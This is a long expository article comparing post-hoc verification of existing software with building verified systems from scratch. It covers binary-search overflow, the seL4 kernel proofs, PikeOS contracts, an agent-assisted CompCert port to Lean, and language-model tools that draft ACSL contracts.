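# Verifying existing software versus building verified software from scratch

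## What a proof about software needs, and what existing code lacks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property on every input the proof covers. The property comes from a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must do or must never do. Klein recalls in *Operating System Verification* that formal verification promised a great deal in the 1970s and delivered little. It has since reached working software. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty verified systems in use, including compilers, cryptographic libraries, an airport shuttle and several operating-system kernels.

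Many of those systems were built for verification, which means designing the code, specification and proof together from the start, as the seL4 kernel team did. Most software was not built this way. Existing code, or legacy code, is code already in use that nobody wrote to be verified, even if it was released last month. Proving properties of it afterwards is called retrofit or post-hoc verification. The choice between retrofit verification and building new software depends largely on what a proof requires before it can begin.

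### Testing and proving

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Meyer, in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, points out that a failing test is a proof that the program is wrong, since one counterexample is enough. Passing tests prove much less, because even a routine that multiplies two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible input pairs, too many to run. A proof can cover every pair at once because it works from the program's text without executing it.

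When a proof attempt fails, the program may still be correct, which matters a good deal for old code. No tool can decide correctness for every program in finite time. Huang and colleagues describe a daily practice in which people try to verify, get stuck, adjust the program, the specification or the proof, and try again. With a program somebody else wrote years ago, the engineer often can't tell whether the obstacle is a real bug, a missing hint to the prover, or a prover searching in the wrong place.

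### Binary search, proved

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot hold the value, and repeating. It is the traditional example in this field because it is short and people get it wrong. Jon Bentley, the author of *Programming Pearls*, set it as an exercise for professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs. According to Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, roughly 90% of them still had bugs after thirty minutes of testing and fixing. Here is a version for an array `a` of `n` elements, numbered from 0:

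```
low = 0
high = n
while low < high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2      # rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:
        low = mid + 1
    else:
        high = mid
return low
```

A contract states what a function requires of its caller (the precondition) and what it guarantees in return (the postcondition). The precondition here is that the array is sorted, meaning a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever 0 ≤ i < j < n. The postcondition is that the returned index lies between 0 and n, that every element before it is smaller than `key`, and that every element from it onwards is at least `key`. The index is therefore the first position of `key` if `key` is in the array, and otherwise the place where `key` would go.

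A contract can easily be true but too weak for callers to rely on. The Viper Project's *Binary Search*, a tutorial for a verifier of Go programs called Gobra, starts with a contract that lets the search report a hit only when the value is in the array and a miss only when it is not. In the array 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, a caller searching for 1 cannot prove that the result will be index 1, because the contract doesn't specify which of the two 1s the search will return.

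The proof also needs an invariant, a condition that holds at every pass of a loop, or whenever a data structure is at rest. For this loop it has three parts:

- 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n
- every element before position `low` is smaller than `key`
- every element from position `high` onwards is at least `key`

At the start `low` is 0 and `high` is n, so no elements lie before `low` or from `high` onwards, and the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the start of a pass, with low < high. Then low + high is at least 2·low and less than 2·high, so halving and rounding down gives low ≤ mid < high, and `mid` is a valid position in the array. If a[mid] is smaller than `key`, everything before it is too, because the array is sorted, so setting `low` to mid + 1 keeps the invariant. Otherwise everything from `mid` onwards is at least `key`, so setting `high` to `mid` keeps the invariant. Either way the gap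 between `low` and `high` shrinks, so the loop must stop. When it stops, low = high, and the invariant is then the postcondition.

This is deductive verification, which means proving by logical inference that code meets its contracts, with an automatic or an interactive prover. In practice the programmer writes the contract and the invariant into the source as annotations (contracts, invariants and proof hints meant for a verification tool), and an automatic prover fills in the steps. A proof against a full specification establishes functional correctness, which means that the program does everything its specification says. A weaker goal is memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes memory it should not. For binary search, memory safety only requires that `mid` always points inside the array.

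### The same proof on a 32-bit machine

The reasoning above is correct for mathematical integers, but a Java `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 1,600,000,000, both fit, but their sum of 3,100,000,000 is too large. Java in effect subtracts 2^32 from it, which gives −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, so the program tries to read an element before the start of the array. The step low ≤ mid is false, and the rest of the proof, which depends on it, fails. The addition gives the programmer no warning. The coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) quote the Java language specification, which says that the integer operators "do not indicate overflow or underflow in any way".

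A real search would fail before it reached those two values. In an array of 1.6 billion elements, a search for something near the end has low = 800,000,001 on its second pass, and the sum is already 2,400,000,001.

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that Bloch's binary search for Java's standard library had been in circulation for about nine years when the fault broke a user's program. Bentley's version in *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had proved and tested, had contained the same fault for two decades. The bug report, OpenJDK's *JDK 5045582* (2004), describes a search for the last element of an array of 1.1 billion bytes. The program crashed with the index −1,064,671,149. Working through the arithmetic by hand gives five correct passes, then that index on the sixth. The report also lists the same calculation in two other parts of the library.

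The fix is to compute `low + (high − low) / 2`. The difference of two valid positions cannot overflow, and the result never exceeds `high`.

Bloch concluded that programs must be tested as well as proved. That is fair, but testing also missed this fault, because the tests used arrays that were too small. Buchholz notes in *Big.java*, the regression test for the fault, that a proper test needs too much memory, and suggests running it on a machine that can spare 25 gigabytes. The proof missed the fault because it allowed integers larger than the program could represent. Bentley had partly recognized this problem. Meyer quotes a remark from the original article that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards", followed by the question of how one would rule out "word overflow".

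Whether the faulty line counts as a fault depends on the machine model, that is, on the assumptions a proof makes about how the computer behaves. Python's own library still contained it as of version 3.13, Dasdan notes, and there it is harmless, because Python's integers grow as large as they need to. Verification tools differ in the same way:

| Tool | Arithmetic it assumes | Treatment of (low + high) / 2 |
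|---|---|---|
| Gobra, default setting | no overflow checks | accepts it |
| Gobra, overflow checks on | 64-bit integers, or 32-bit on request | rejects it for a large enough array |
| OpenJML, default setting | Java's integers, with overflow treated as an error | rejects it |
| Dafny | unbounded integers | accepts it unless the programmer states a limit |

The Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* describes Gobra's two settings and a program with an array of 2^31 elements that passes under 64-bit integers and fails under 32-bit ones. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, lets the user choose arithmetic that wraps silently, wraps and raises an error, or is unbounded. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, Dasdan had to write the 32-bit limit into the code as an explicit assertion before the verifier rejected the old line and passed the repaired one.

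A proof is always relative to a specification and a machine model. Its trusted base is everything it assumes to be correct: the specification, the machine model, the proof checker and, for proofs about source code, usually the compiler that turns the source into machine instructions. Klein regards the checker as essentially a solved problem. Proof assistants, which are programs such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean in which people write and check proofs step by step, can route every inference through a core small enough for people to inspect. Most of the remaining risk, in Klein's account, lies in translating what people want into logic. Verification can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes the program people wanted.

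### Other ways to a proof

Deductive verification requires a lot of human effort. Some methods require less, such as model checking, which automatically searches a program's possible states, or an abstraction of them, for a violation of a property. The abstraction makes the search feasible but also produces false alarms. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that records only whether each integer is zero. That model doesn't distinguish 1 from 2, so the checker may report that two variables are equal when they never are, and someone has to refine the model.

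Abstract interpretation is automatic analysis that computes an over-approximation of all values a program can take. To find out whether a division by zero can occur, an analyser might track only the sign of each variable. The sum of two positive numbers is positive, but their difference could have any sign, so the analyser has to allow for zero even where zero never occurs. If the analyser finds no possible violation, there is none. These automatic methods suit old code because they take the program as given and work with languages that nobody designed for proof. However, they can prove a smaller range of properties, as Huang and colleagues point out.

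A refinement proof shows that a more abstract description of a system allows every behaviour of a concrete program, so any property proved for all behaviours of the description also holds for the program. Refinement suits projects that start with the abstract description and develop the program from it. For existing code, somebody must first produce that description.

### What existing code lacks

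Binary search is an easy example because its purpose can be stated in one sentence and it uses only its own variables and one array. In *Deductive Verification of Legacy Code*, Beckert, Bormer and Grahl worked on harder examples, parts of an industrial microkernel and an electronic voting system, both of which other people had written without verification in mind. Most of the difficulties they report come from lacking things that a project built for verification has from the start.

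The most obvious thing a proof needs and existing code lacks is a specification. Existing code has at best documentation, which is usually informal and incomplete, so the engineer must infer what the programmers intended from the documentation and the source code.

Existing code also lacks recorded invariants. Whoever wrote a loop presumably had some idea why it worked, but the program runs just as well if they never wrote it down. In the version of the tutorial that appeared in Communications of the ACM, Meyer admits that the finished invariant for binary search looks like something pulled out of a hat, but says it is not mysterious if one develops it together with the loop. Someone verifying existing code always starts with the loop already finished. Missing invariants for data structures cause more trouble, since many functions may rely on the same unwritten condition, and a wrong guess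 spoils all their proofs.

Deductive verification handles large programs by treating one function at a time and relying on the contracts of the functions it calls. This works well when the boundaries between modules are easy to describe. In the voting system, the code that counted votes was interleaved with calls to a logger. Logging changed the program's global state, so a deductive proof had to establish that it did not affect the election result, and Beckert and colleagues found that this took a lot of effort. If counting and logging had used separate data from the outset, there would have been little to prove. Shared data also makes contracts depend on one another, so the effort grows faster than the number of modules.

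The last thing existing code lacks is a restricted language. Verified projects often choose one on purpose, such as SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. Other programmers use whatever their language offers, including features that a verifier may not support. KeY, the verifier that Beckert and colleagues used on the voting system, does not cover all of Java. Its feature list, *Supported Java Features*, lists generics and lambdas as candidates for a future version and describes floating-point arithmetic as hard for theorem provers in principle. Even supported features can make verification harder. The voting server converted its vote counts into a text message and then into bytes before returning them, which made a simple function extremely difficult to verify. Beckert and colleagues stress that code can follow best practice and be easy to read and maintain, but still be hard to verify.

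Someone who wants a guarantee about existing code can respond to these gaps in four ways:

- **Prove it as it stands.** The engineer adds specifications and annotations and leaves the executable lines alone.
- **Restructure it.** The engineer rewrites the awkward parts, keeping the behaviour that matters, until a proof goes through.
- **Replace or isolate parts of it.** Verified components take over the most critical jobs, or a barrier keeps faults in the unverified code away from everything else.
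- **Build anew.** A team designs a fresh system for proof and retires the old one.

Beckert and colleagues accept that a rewrite may well take less work than verifying the existing code when a whole system needs full functional correctness, but they think it is rarely the best option. The new code would also have to match the old in speed and ease of maintenance, and the developers' knowledge of the old code would lose most of its value. Users who trust a program after years of service would not automatically trust a newly verified replacement.

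## Building a system in order to prove it: the seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. Nothing protects the rest of the machine from a fault there, so a single kernel bug can do any amount of damage. A microkernel contains only the code that needs privileged mode and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. Microkernels in the L4 family are fast and have about 10,000 lines of code. Around 2004, a group at National ICT Australia, a research centre, decided that this was small enough for a complete proof. They started with an existing L4 kernel.

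### The pilot on L4

*OS Verification -- Now!* (Tuch, Klein and Heiser, 2005) describes the pilot project. A final-year undergraduate wrote a formal specification of about 2,000 lines, covering most of L4's system calls for threads and messages. L4's reference manual was unusually detailed, but it was still incomplete and ambiguous in many places and inconsistent in a few. The group sometimes had to ask the designers or read the source code to find out what the kernel should do.

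They also attempted a proof about the most complex subsystem, which makes up about 5% of the kernel's source. It maps pages of memory between programs' address spaces and revokes those mappings. The group wrote an abstract description in Isabelle, refined it step by step into a program that followed the old data structures and algorithms, and translated the result into C, instead of verifying the existing code. The new version had only some of the old one's functions, and the group changed the code where necessary to stay within a safe subset of C++, L4's language. The work took 1.5 person-years and 14,000 lines of proof scripts. That is considerably more effort than the original subsystem took, although it includes the time spent finding a method. The work also exposed mismatches between the documents and the code, one of which could have led to a security problem.

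Tuch and colleagues estimated that verifying all of L4 would take about 20 person-years, compared with 5 to 10 to develop such a kernel. They insisted that a verification team be free to change the implementation, and they recommended writing the full formal specification before the code. Both are difficult with an existing kernel. The group went on to write a new one, seL4. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010) explain in *seL4* that they wanted to reduce complexity to make the proof easier, but without giving up speed. The new kernel also managed memory and access rights differently from L4.

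### Three descriptions of one kernel

Kernel programmers and proof specialists needed something they could both work on, so they chose a prototype in Haskell, a functional language whose programs translate readily into logic. The programmers wrote increasingly complete versions and connected them to a hardware simulator so that real user programs could run on them. The proof team imported the prototype into Isabelle to reason about it, and the two teams repeated the cycle until the design was stable.

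Haskell was unsuitable for the finished kernel because it is too slow and needs a run-time system much bigger than the kernel. The programmers therefore translated the prototype into C by hand. Nobody has to trust that translation, since the proof covers the C code.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each system call does, using sets, lists and functions, and allows any acceptable result where there are several. For example, its scheduler may pick any ready thread or the idle thread. The executable model, which comes from the Haskell prototype, also specifies how the kernel does it. Its scheduler searches a set of priority queues and takes threads of equal priority in turn. The C code adds pointers, machine words and the layout of memory.

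Call the specification A and the executable model E. To prove that E refines A, the team defined a relation R between their states and showed this for every possible step:

> If R(σ, s) holds and E can go from s to s′, then A can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

Applying this at each step shows that every run of E has a matching run of A. R also requires everything visible from outside the kernel to be equal, so no user program can observe E doing something that A forbids. A second proof of the same kind shows that the C code refines E, and the two proofs together show that it refines A.

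The scheduler is an example of where the proof took work. Suppose the executable specification, E, takes thread t from the front of a queue. The matching step of the abstract specification, A, must pick t from the set of threads that are ready to run, so the team had to prove that every queued thread is ready. The queues repeat information already held in the thread states, purely for speed, and the proof had to show that the queues and thread states always agree.

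In all three descriptions, a user program may change any memory it can access, in any way. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

### Design choices and the proof work they saved

Kernels keep much of their state in global data structures such as the scheduler's queues. An invariant about a queue has to hold for the whole kernel, since a stray pointer write in any function could break it. Haskell makes side effects on this state explicit, so the designers noticed them early and could limit them.

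Memory management is usually even harder to verify. A kernel that allocates and frees its own memory must never reuse a block that something still refers to, and each place that frees memory needs its own argument. The seL4 kernel instead hands all free memory to a user program at startup. To create a thread, for example, that program gives the kernel a piece of memory to hold the thread's data. Every access requires a capability, a token that names an object and the rights to it, and the kernel keeps a tree recording which capability came from which. Reclaiming memory, the difficult case, then happens in one place, and the tree lets the kernel check for remaining references locally instead of searching the whole system. The proof also does not need to show that the allocation policy is sensible, because the policy is outside the kernel. A system's security still depends on that policy, but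 it can be verified separately.

Concurrency adds many cases to a proof, which must cover every order in which the steps of two activities can interleave. Klein and colleagues limited the verification to one processor and disabled interrupts while the kernel runs. During operations that take too long for this, such as deleting a large object, the kernel checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it exits the operation completely, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation. The proof therefore never has to consider two kernel activities at once. The kernel also keeps its own data in memory that is always mapped, which prevents page faults in kernel code. All drivers except a simple timer run as user programs.

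The last set of choices concerns the C language, where the programmers accepted a number of restrictions:

| Restriction in seL4's C code | What it saves in the proof |
|---|---|
| No taking the address of a local variable | A write through a pointer can never change a local variable |
| No calls through function pointers | Every call has one known target |
| No `goto`, no fall-through in `switch` | Control flow follows the structure of the source |
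| Limits on side effects inside expressions | C's unspecified order of evaluation makes no difference |
| A generator for packed data fields | The tool writes the C code, its specification and its proof together |

The first restriction was the most awkward because C programmers routinely pass the address of a local variable to get a result back. The team returned structures directly or used global variables instead. Old C code contains many calls that pass local addresses, so anyone applying the same proof method to it would have to rewrite every instance or extend the method.

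### Effort, and the faults found

Designing, documenting, specifying, prototyping, coding and testing seL4 took about 30 person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into language frameworks, proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and 11 went into work specific to seL4. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* puts the whole project at about 25 person-years because it includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. The result was 200,000 lines of Isabelle for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The team finished on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof.

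The refinement from specification to executable model took almost three times as much effort as the refinement from model to C, and 80% of the effort on the first refinement went into establishing invariants. By these figures, invariants took more than half of the work specific to seL4. A record of its invariants is one of the main things existing code lacks, and establishing them took this much effort for seL4 even though the designers were available to explain and change their own code.

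The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the model. Around half of them corrected real errors in algorithms or design, such as missing checks on what users pass to the kernel. The others only made the proof easier, and Klein and colleagues consider the freedom to make such changes essential to finishing on time. The second refinement found 160 bugs in the C code. Testing, early use and static analysis had also found 16 of them. Most were typos, misread specifications or incomplete updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Because this was new code, these numbers are weak evidence of how many faults a proof would find in a kernel that had been in use for ten years.

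### What the proof assumed, and what has been added

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code were correct. It also assumed that the kernel used the processor's caches properly, and it treated part of the kernel's own virtual memory less rigorously than the rest.

Researchers have since removed the compiler from that list on two kinds of processor, using a separate tool that proves the compiled binary has the same meaning as the C code in the proof. They have also proved two security properties, integrity (a program cannot change data without authority) and confidentiality (it cannot learn data without authority). Proof coverage depends on the processor and the configuration. The account below draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, and announcements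 by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification.

| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arm, 64-bit | yes | yes, 2025 | yes, August 2026 | no |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, mixed-criticality | yes, June 2026 | no | no | no |
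| x86, 64-bit | yes | no | no | no |

The mixed-criticality version gives tasks strict budgets of processor time, so that critical and less critical tasks can share a machine. Its proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way. Every verified configuration uses a single processor core. The Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules a proof for a version with a separate kernel on each core for the third quarter of 2028. The proofs do not yet cover startup or the hardware mechanism that restricts which memory a device can reach. They also do not rule out timing leaks, where one program learns something from how long another takes.

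Two releases in 2026 showed what those gaps mean in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a critical fault on 32-bit Arm that had been in every earlier version, including verified configurations. A program with enough access rights could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. The proof openly assumed that cache operations were correct. Another fault, in code that switches between programs, also lay in a stated assumption. A third let a malicious virtual machine and its monitor run their own code in kernel mode, but only in unverified x86 configurations. For the next release the developers audited the code outside the proofs, and the Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of the problems. All three faults lay outside what the proof claims to cover, which supports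 the builders' account of it, even though the cache fault could crash a verified kernel.

### The builders' case and its limits

Klein and colleagues found that the proof pushed the designers towards the simplest way of doing things, which improved the kernel. They also think the Haskell prototype saved effort, because they spent 30 person-months, compared with about 6 person-years for Pistachio, an earlier L4 kernel. They expected another new kernel built and proved the same way to take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. That would be only twice what a standard formula predicts for an ordinary kernel of that size. Klein himself estimated 8 to 10 person-years for the proof alone, with the same team, so the forecast is rather uncertain.

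They also argue that a proof changes what people have to examine. Certification bodies largely assess how a team worked, including its tests, inspections and documents. Klein points out that with a machine-checked proof, it no longer matters who wrote the code or how. An evaluator can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions instead of the 7,500 lines of C.

Size is the most obvious limit. Heiser (2026), in an overview also called *seL4*, says that effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work. Ten independent modules of the original size would take only ten times the work, but Heiser calls that highly optimistic, and a microkernel can hardly be divided into modules because its functions depend on one another so closely. Klein expected ordinary applications to be better suited to proof in this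 respect, but still thought that proving the functional correctness of millions of lines was out of reach at the time.

A new kernel also lacks the software people want to run. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser describes it as "the assembly language of OSes". Most of its early successes involved its creators or graduates of their university. It has still been used in working products, including autonomous aircraft (among them a helicopter) and electric cars that NIO has sold since 2024.

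Someone has to write the missing parts or bring them over from other systems. Heiser's group does both in LionsOS, an operating system it builds on seL4. A second-year student wrote its Ethernet driver for one common chip in 569 lines, against 4,775 for the Linux driver. But nobody can rewrite every driver, so LionsOS can also run unmodified Linux drivers, usually each in its own virtual machine. Heiser advises against using them for safety-critical devices, because each brings in a large body of unproved code. These drivers also run more slowly.

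Heiser maintains that such a driver cannot compromise the rest of the system. This isolation depends partly on hardware that restricts a device's access to memory, and the verified configurations leave that mechanism out. The isolation may well be sound, but the seL4 proofs do not establish all of it.

### CompCert, moved to Lean in six weeks

People did all the work counted in person-years above. A 2026 project suggests how much of that work machines can now do, at least for a system that people had already designed to be verified. CompCert is a C compiler developed together with its proof in Rocq. Its main theorem is that when compilation succeeds, the assembly program does only what the C source allows, unless the source runs into undefined behaviour. The first verified version took about three person-years over five years.

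Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved the core of the current version of CompCert to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many coding agents in parallel. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs open. Other agents then compared the translation with the original. Their first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that had become `True`. Lean accepts a proof of `True` at once, and the builds had given no warning. Reviewing and repairing the translation used about 59% of the 83.5 billion recorded tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

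Automatic workers then completed all but 471 of the 4,908 proof obligations, and the expert ran sessions in which agents finished the rest. Of the expert's 1,071 messages, three gave technical direction, and most of the others organised the work. The port has 391,963 lines of Lean, including comments and blank lines, while the original has 149,038 lines of Rocq. No theorem shows that the two developments are equivalent. Wang and colleagues tested for equivalence instead, and found identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs they compared at the higher optimisation level.

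Six weeks is not a good estimate of the time needed to verify an ordinary compiler, because the agents started from exact definitions, finished theorem statements and a complete set of invariants, and existing code usually has none of these. However, some of the later work went beyond translation. In 24 hours of active running time, with no further human input, the model GPT-6-astra added three new optimisations to the Lean compiler and proved them correct, and the main theorem still held. The new proofs relied on CompCert's structure, in which each stage of the compiler has its own correctness proof and a new stage can be added without redoing the others.

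## Recovering a specification from code that has none

Every retrofit starts with somebody writing down what the code is supposed to do. The seL4 team did this while the design could still change. For code that is already in use, Beckert and colleagues give three reasons why deductive verification is so hard:

1. It is much more difficult to write a specification afterwards than together with the code.
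2. Existing code is often badly divided into modules, so the effort grows faster than the code.
3. The way the code is written may force the engineer to keep intervening in the proof.

The source code contains the information a proof needs, but the engineer still has to work out which facts the prover cannot deduce, and then how to express them in logic.

Poor modularity comes partly from badly placed boundaries. An engineer can regroup functions into better modules for the proof, but only within the code's existing structure. If two components share one job, verifying them separately requires writing a contract for an interface that nobody designed.

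Working with the prover can also take considerable effort. In the electronic voting system, single proofs needed more than 200,000 rule applications, and one formula could fill several screens. These difficulties multiply because each attempt at a contract takes longer than it would in code written for proof, and functions that depend on one another need many attempts.

### How much annotation code needs

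The specification is usually longer than the program. Beckert and colleagues cite three ratios of specification to code. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues give two more for commercial systems in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, and Chen and Li (2025) report one for Atmosphere, a microkernel they wrote in Rust and designed to be verified.

| Code | Ratio to code | What the ratio counts | Source |
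|---|---|---|---|
| A simple hypervisor | 3:1 | tokens of annotation | Beckert and colleagues |
| Algorithms verified with KeY | 4:1 | lines of specification | Beckert and colleagues |
| seL4 (built for proof) | almost 11:1 | lines of proof script | Beckert and colleagues |
| Hyper-V (existing code) | at most 3:1 | annotations per line of code | Baumann and colleagues |
| PikeOS memory manager (existing code) | 5:1 | lines of specification | Baumann and colleagues |
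| Atmosphere (built for proof) | 3.32:1 | proof to code | Chen and Li |

The units differ too much for a ranking, because an Isabelle script contains the whole proof, while annotations leave most of the proof to an automatic prover. The count is uncertain even for a single system such as seL4, which has about 23 lines of Isabelle for each line of C. The table also contains no evidence that existing code ends up with more annotation than new code. This is compatible with the three reasons above, because the ratios count only the finished text, not discarded attempts.

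### A system call that sets a priority

PikeOS is a commercial microkernel for embedded systems, including avionics, and a research project verified parts of it without changing the code. One of its system calls changes the priority of the thread that makes the call. According to the reference manual, the call sets the priority to a requested value, `newprio`, replaces an invalid or excessive value with an upper limit called the MCP, and returns the thread's "current" priority from before the change. An engineer might turn that into this postcondition:

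> When the call returns, the thread's priority is `newprio` if that is a valid priority no higher than the MCP, and the MCP otherwise. The result is the priority the thread had when the call began.

The call can return a priority different from the one the thread had when the call began, and the thread can have a priority different from the requested one when the call returns. Both outcomes contradict a natural reading of the manual. They are possible because the call is preemptable, so the kernel can suspend it partway and run another thread. Suppose a thread with priority 10 makes the call to set its priority to 30. If another thread sets the first thread's priority to 20 before the kernel reads the old priority, the call returns 20 instead of 10. If the other thread instead sets the priority to 5 just after the kernel has written 30, the first thread has priority 5 when its call returns.

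Baumann and colleagues point out that "current priority" is vague in such a call, and that the postcondition holds only if no other system call changes the priority in between. The manual does not settle which moment counts, but the code does. Baumann, Blasum and Bormer, in *Verification of System Calls in PikeOS*, set the manual's description beside the C function that does the work. It switches interrupts off, saves the old priority and then writes the new one. On a single processor, no other thread can run between those last two steps. A correct postcondition therefore has to refer to a moment inside the call:

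> At some moment during the call, the thread's priority changes from the returned value to p in a single step. If no other call then changes the priority, it is still p on return.

The difference matters to anyone who saves the returned value to restore it later. In the first example, that programmer would restore 20.

### Where a specification can come from

PikeOS has plenty of documentation, but it is organised by platform and architecture for maintenance, which limited its use for writing contracts. Baumann and colleagues recommend documents about the architecture and implementation over those for end users. They also consider the developers a vital source of information, especially about the invariants of data structures. A data structure's source code often doesn't show which of its properties matter, because that depends on which ones other functions rely on.

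A published standard is more precise than a manual, and it is independent of the code. In *Function Contracts and Beyond*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FIPS 204, the US standard that defines the ML-DSA digital signature scheme. They proved, under stated assumptions, that when the key generation and signing functions of an existing C library succeed, they compute what a mathematical model of the standard's algorithms prescribes. But few programs implement a published standard. A signature standard also gives little guidance on questions such as who frees a buffer or what state a failed call leaves behind.

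Tests are precise about individual inputs. A tool called Daikon generalises from them: it records the values of variables while a program runs and proposes recurring patterns as specifications. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoACSL*, note that such a specification is certain only for the inputs in those runs. Tests of binary search on small arrays, for example, would support the false rule that `low + high` never exceeds a few thousand. (Researchers have since turned some test programs into theorems about all inputs, which a later section describes.)

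A function's callers show what it must deliver. They can also save work, because existing code is sometimes far more general than its one use requires, and a contract for that use alone is much simpler. But a contract fitted to today's callers may be too weak for a future one, and a published library may come with no callers.

The code is always available and shows exactly what the program does. Baumann and colleagues found that reading it was a practical way to write a first version of the annotations, but they warn that the resulting specification may repeat the code's mistakes. This could easily happen with the old binary search in Java, which contains an addition that can overflow. An engineer trying to verify it would get stuck at that addition. Adding a precondition that the array has at most 2^30 elements (about 1.07 billion) would complete the proof, but the verifier would then report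 success because the fault had become part of the specification.

This danger mainly concerns the requirement, the property that people actually want. Most contracts in a large proof are auxiliary steps towards the requirement, and the prover checks each precondition wherever one function calls another. If the requirement comes from an independent source, an auxiliary contract that faithfully describes a relevant fault will make the proof fail further up. Nothing checks the preconditions at the outer edge of the program, so they become assumptions about the users. Baumann and colleagues therefore want verifiers to mark requirements and auxiliary annotations differently, so that a certifier can tell exactly which annotations express the requirement. VCC, the C verifier they used on PikeOS, doesn't distinguish between the two.

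### Working down and working up

Baumann and colleagues advise against two extremes in writing the contracts of a large program. One is to start at the top of the call graph with the weakest contracts that meet the requirement, then work down, giving each function the weakest contract its callers can manage with. The other is to start with functions that call nothing else and give each one the strongest contract its code satisfies. Both are simple in theory, but a very strong contract is hard to prove for the function itself, and a very weak one makes its callers hard to prove.

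Working down from the top-level functions keeps attention on the goal, but the engineer overlooks limits that appear only in the implementation, such as the maximum size of a table. These limits show that the preconditions higher up are too weak, and the engineer has to redo every proof that relied on them. Working up avoids much of this repetition because precise contracts for small functions seldom need to change. However, it takes a lot of work, and much of the detail is never used. Requiring an array index to be within bounds is easier than specifying what happens when it isn't, but the engineer can't tell whether the requirement is acceptable without looking at the callers. Working up also has no starting point among functions that call each other recursively.

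Even the form of a contract makes a difference. Take a function that returns the integer square root r of a number x. Its postcondition could be either of these:

- r² ≤ x < (r + 1)²
- every y from 0 to r satisfies y² ≤ x, and every z greater than r satisfies z² > x

Two specifications can describe the same behaviour, but a caller's proof may succeed with one and get stuck with the other, depending on the tool and what the caller needs.

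Beckert and colleagues recommend starting at several points at once and refining the contracts in short rounds until the guarantees of the called functions meet the requirements of their callers. They suggest analysing the call graph first. Their voting system had no recursive calls, so they could work mostly upwards from called functions to callers. For PikeOS, which has many small functions that share data, Baumann and colleagues propose running a bounded model checker in each round as a lightweight check. It follows function calls and unrolls loops up to a fixed limit, so it needs no auxiliary contracts. It cannot prove a contract correct for all runs, but if it finds a violation within the limit, it produces a concrete run that breaks the contract, which is much easier to understand than a failed proof.

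### Contracts written by language models

Language models can now draft contracts in large numbers. Zhou and colleagues' tool, AutoACSL, writes them in ACSL, the annotation language of the C verifier Frama-C. It first uses static analysis to extract the arithmetic on the inputs, the loops and recursion, and each path through a function with its result. It turns these into instructions for the model, runs Frama-C on the answer, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. In a test on 604 C programs using Gemini-3, AutoACSL produced contracts free of syntax errors for 98% of the programs, and the full-proof rate was 96%.

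In AutoACSL's own example, a function adds up an array and divides the sum by `size`. AutoACSL asks the model for a postcondition for each path, stating that the result is what the code computes on that path. It also asks for preconditions that rule out overflow and division by zero. If the programmer had divided by `size − 1` by mistake, the same procedure would call for a postcondition with `size − 1` in it, and the proof could succeed just as well. An overflow that users might encounter is ruled out by a precondition, like the limit of 2^30 elements above. The 96% therefore measures how often the model can describe existing code in a form that the prover accepts. Such descriptions are useful as auxiliary contracts, but they aren't evidence that the programs do what anyone intended.

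A contract can also pass because it promises very little. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, look for weak contracts by mutating the program. Once Frama-C has accepted a contract, their tool makes changes to the code, such as replacing an operator, and runs the verifier again on each changed version. The strength of the contract is the share of changed versions that it rejects:

> strength = (changed versions that violate the contract) / (all changed versions)

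A contract for binary search might promise only that the result lies between 0 and n. If the tool replaces `a[mid] < key` with `a[mid] > key`, the search no longer works, but its result still lies between 0 and n, so the contract is too weak to exclude the broken version. When the score is below 75%, SpecSyn shows the model one of the altered versions that the contract allows and prompts the model for a contract that excludes it, for up to five rounds. It tries to filter out changes that make no difference by discarding any version that compiles to the same binary as the original.

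Ma and colleagues tested SpecSyn on 50 programs, averaging 456 lines per file, for which they had reference contracts. With GPT-5, 96.68% of the generated contract clauses were correct, and they covered 75.91% of the reference clauses. Without the refinement step, coverage fell to 63.25%. The coding agent Codex, using the same model, covered 68.05%. In a second test, SpecSyn's contracts were strong enough to prove 1,022 of 1,421 target properties, compared with 883 for Codex's.

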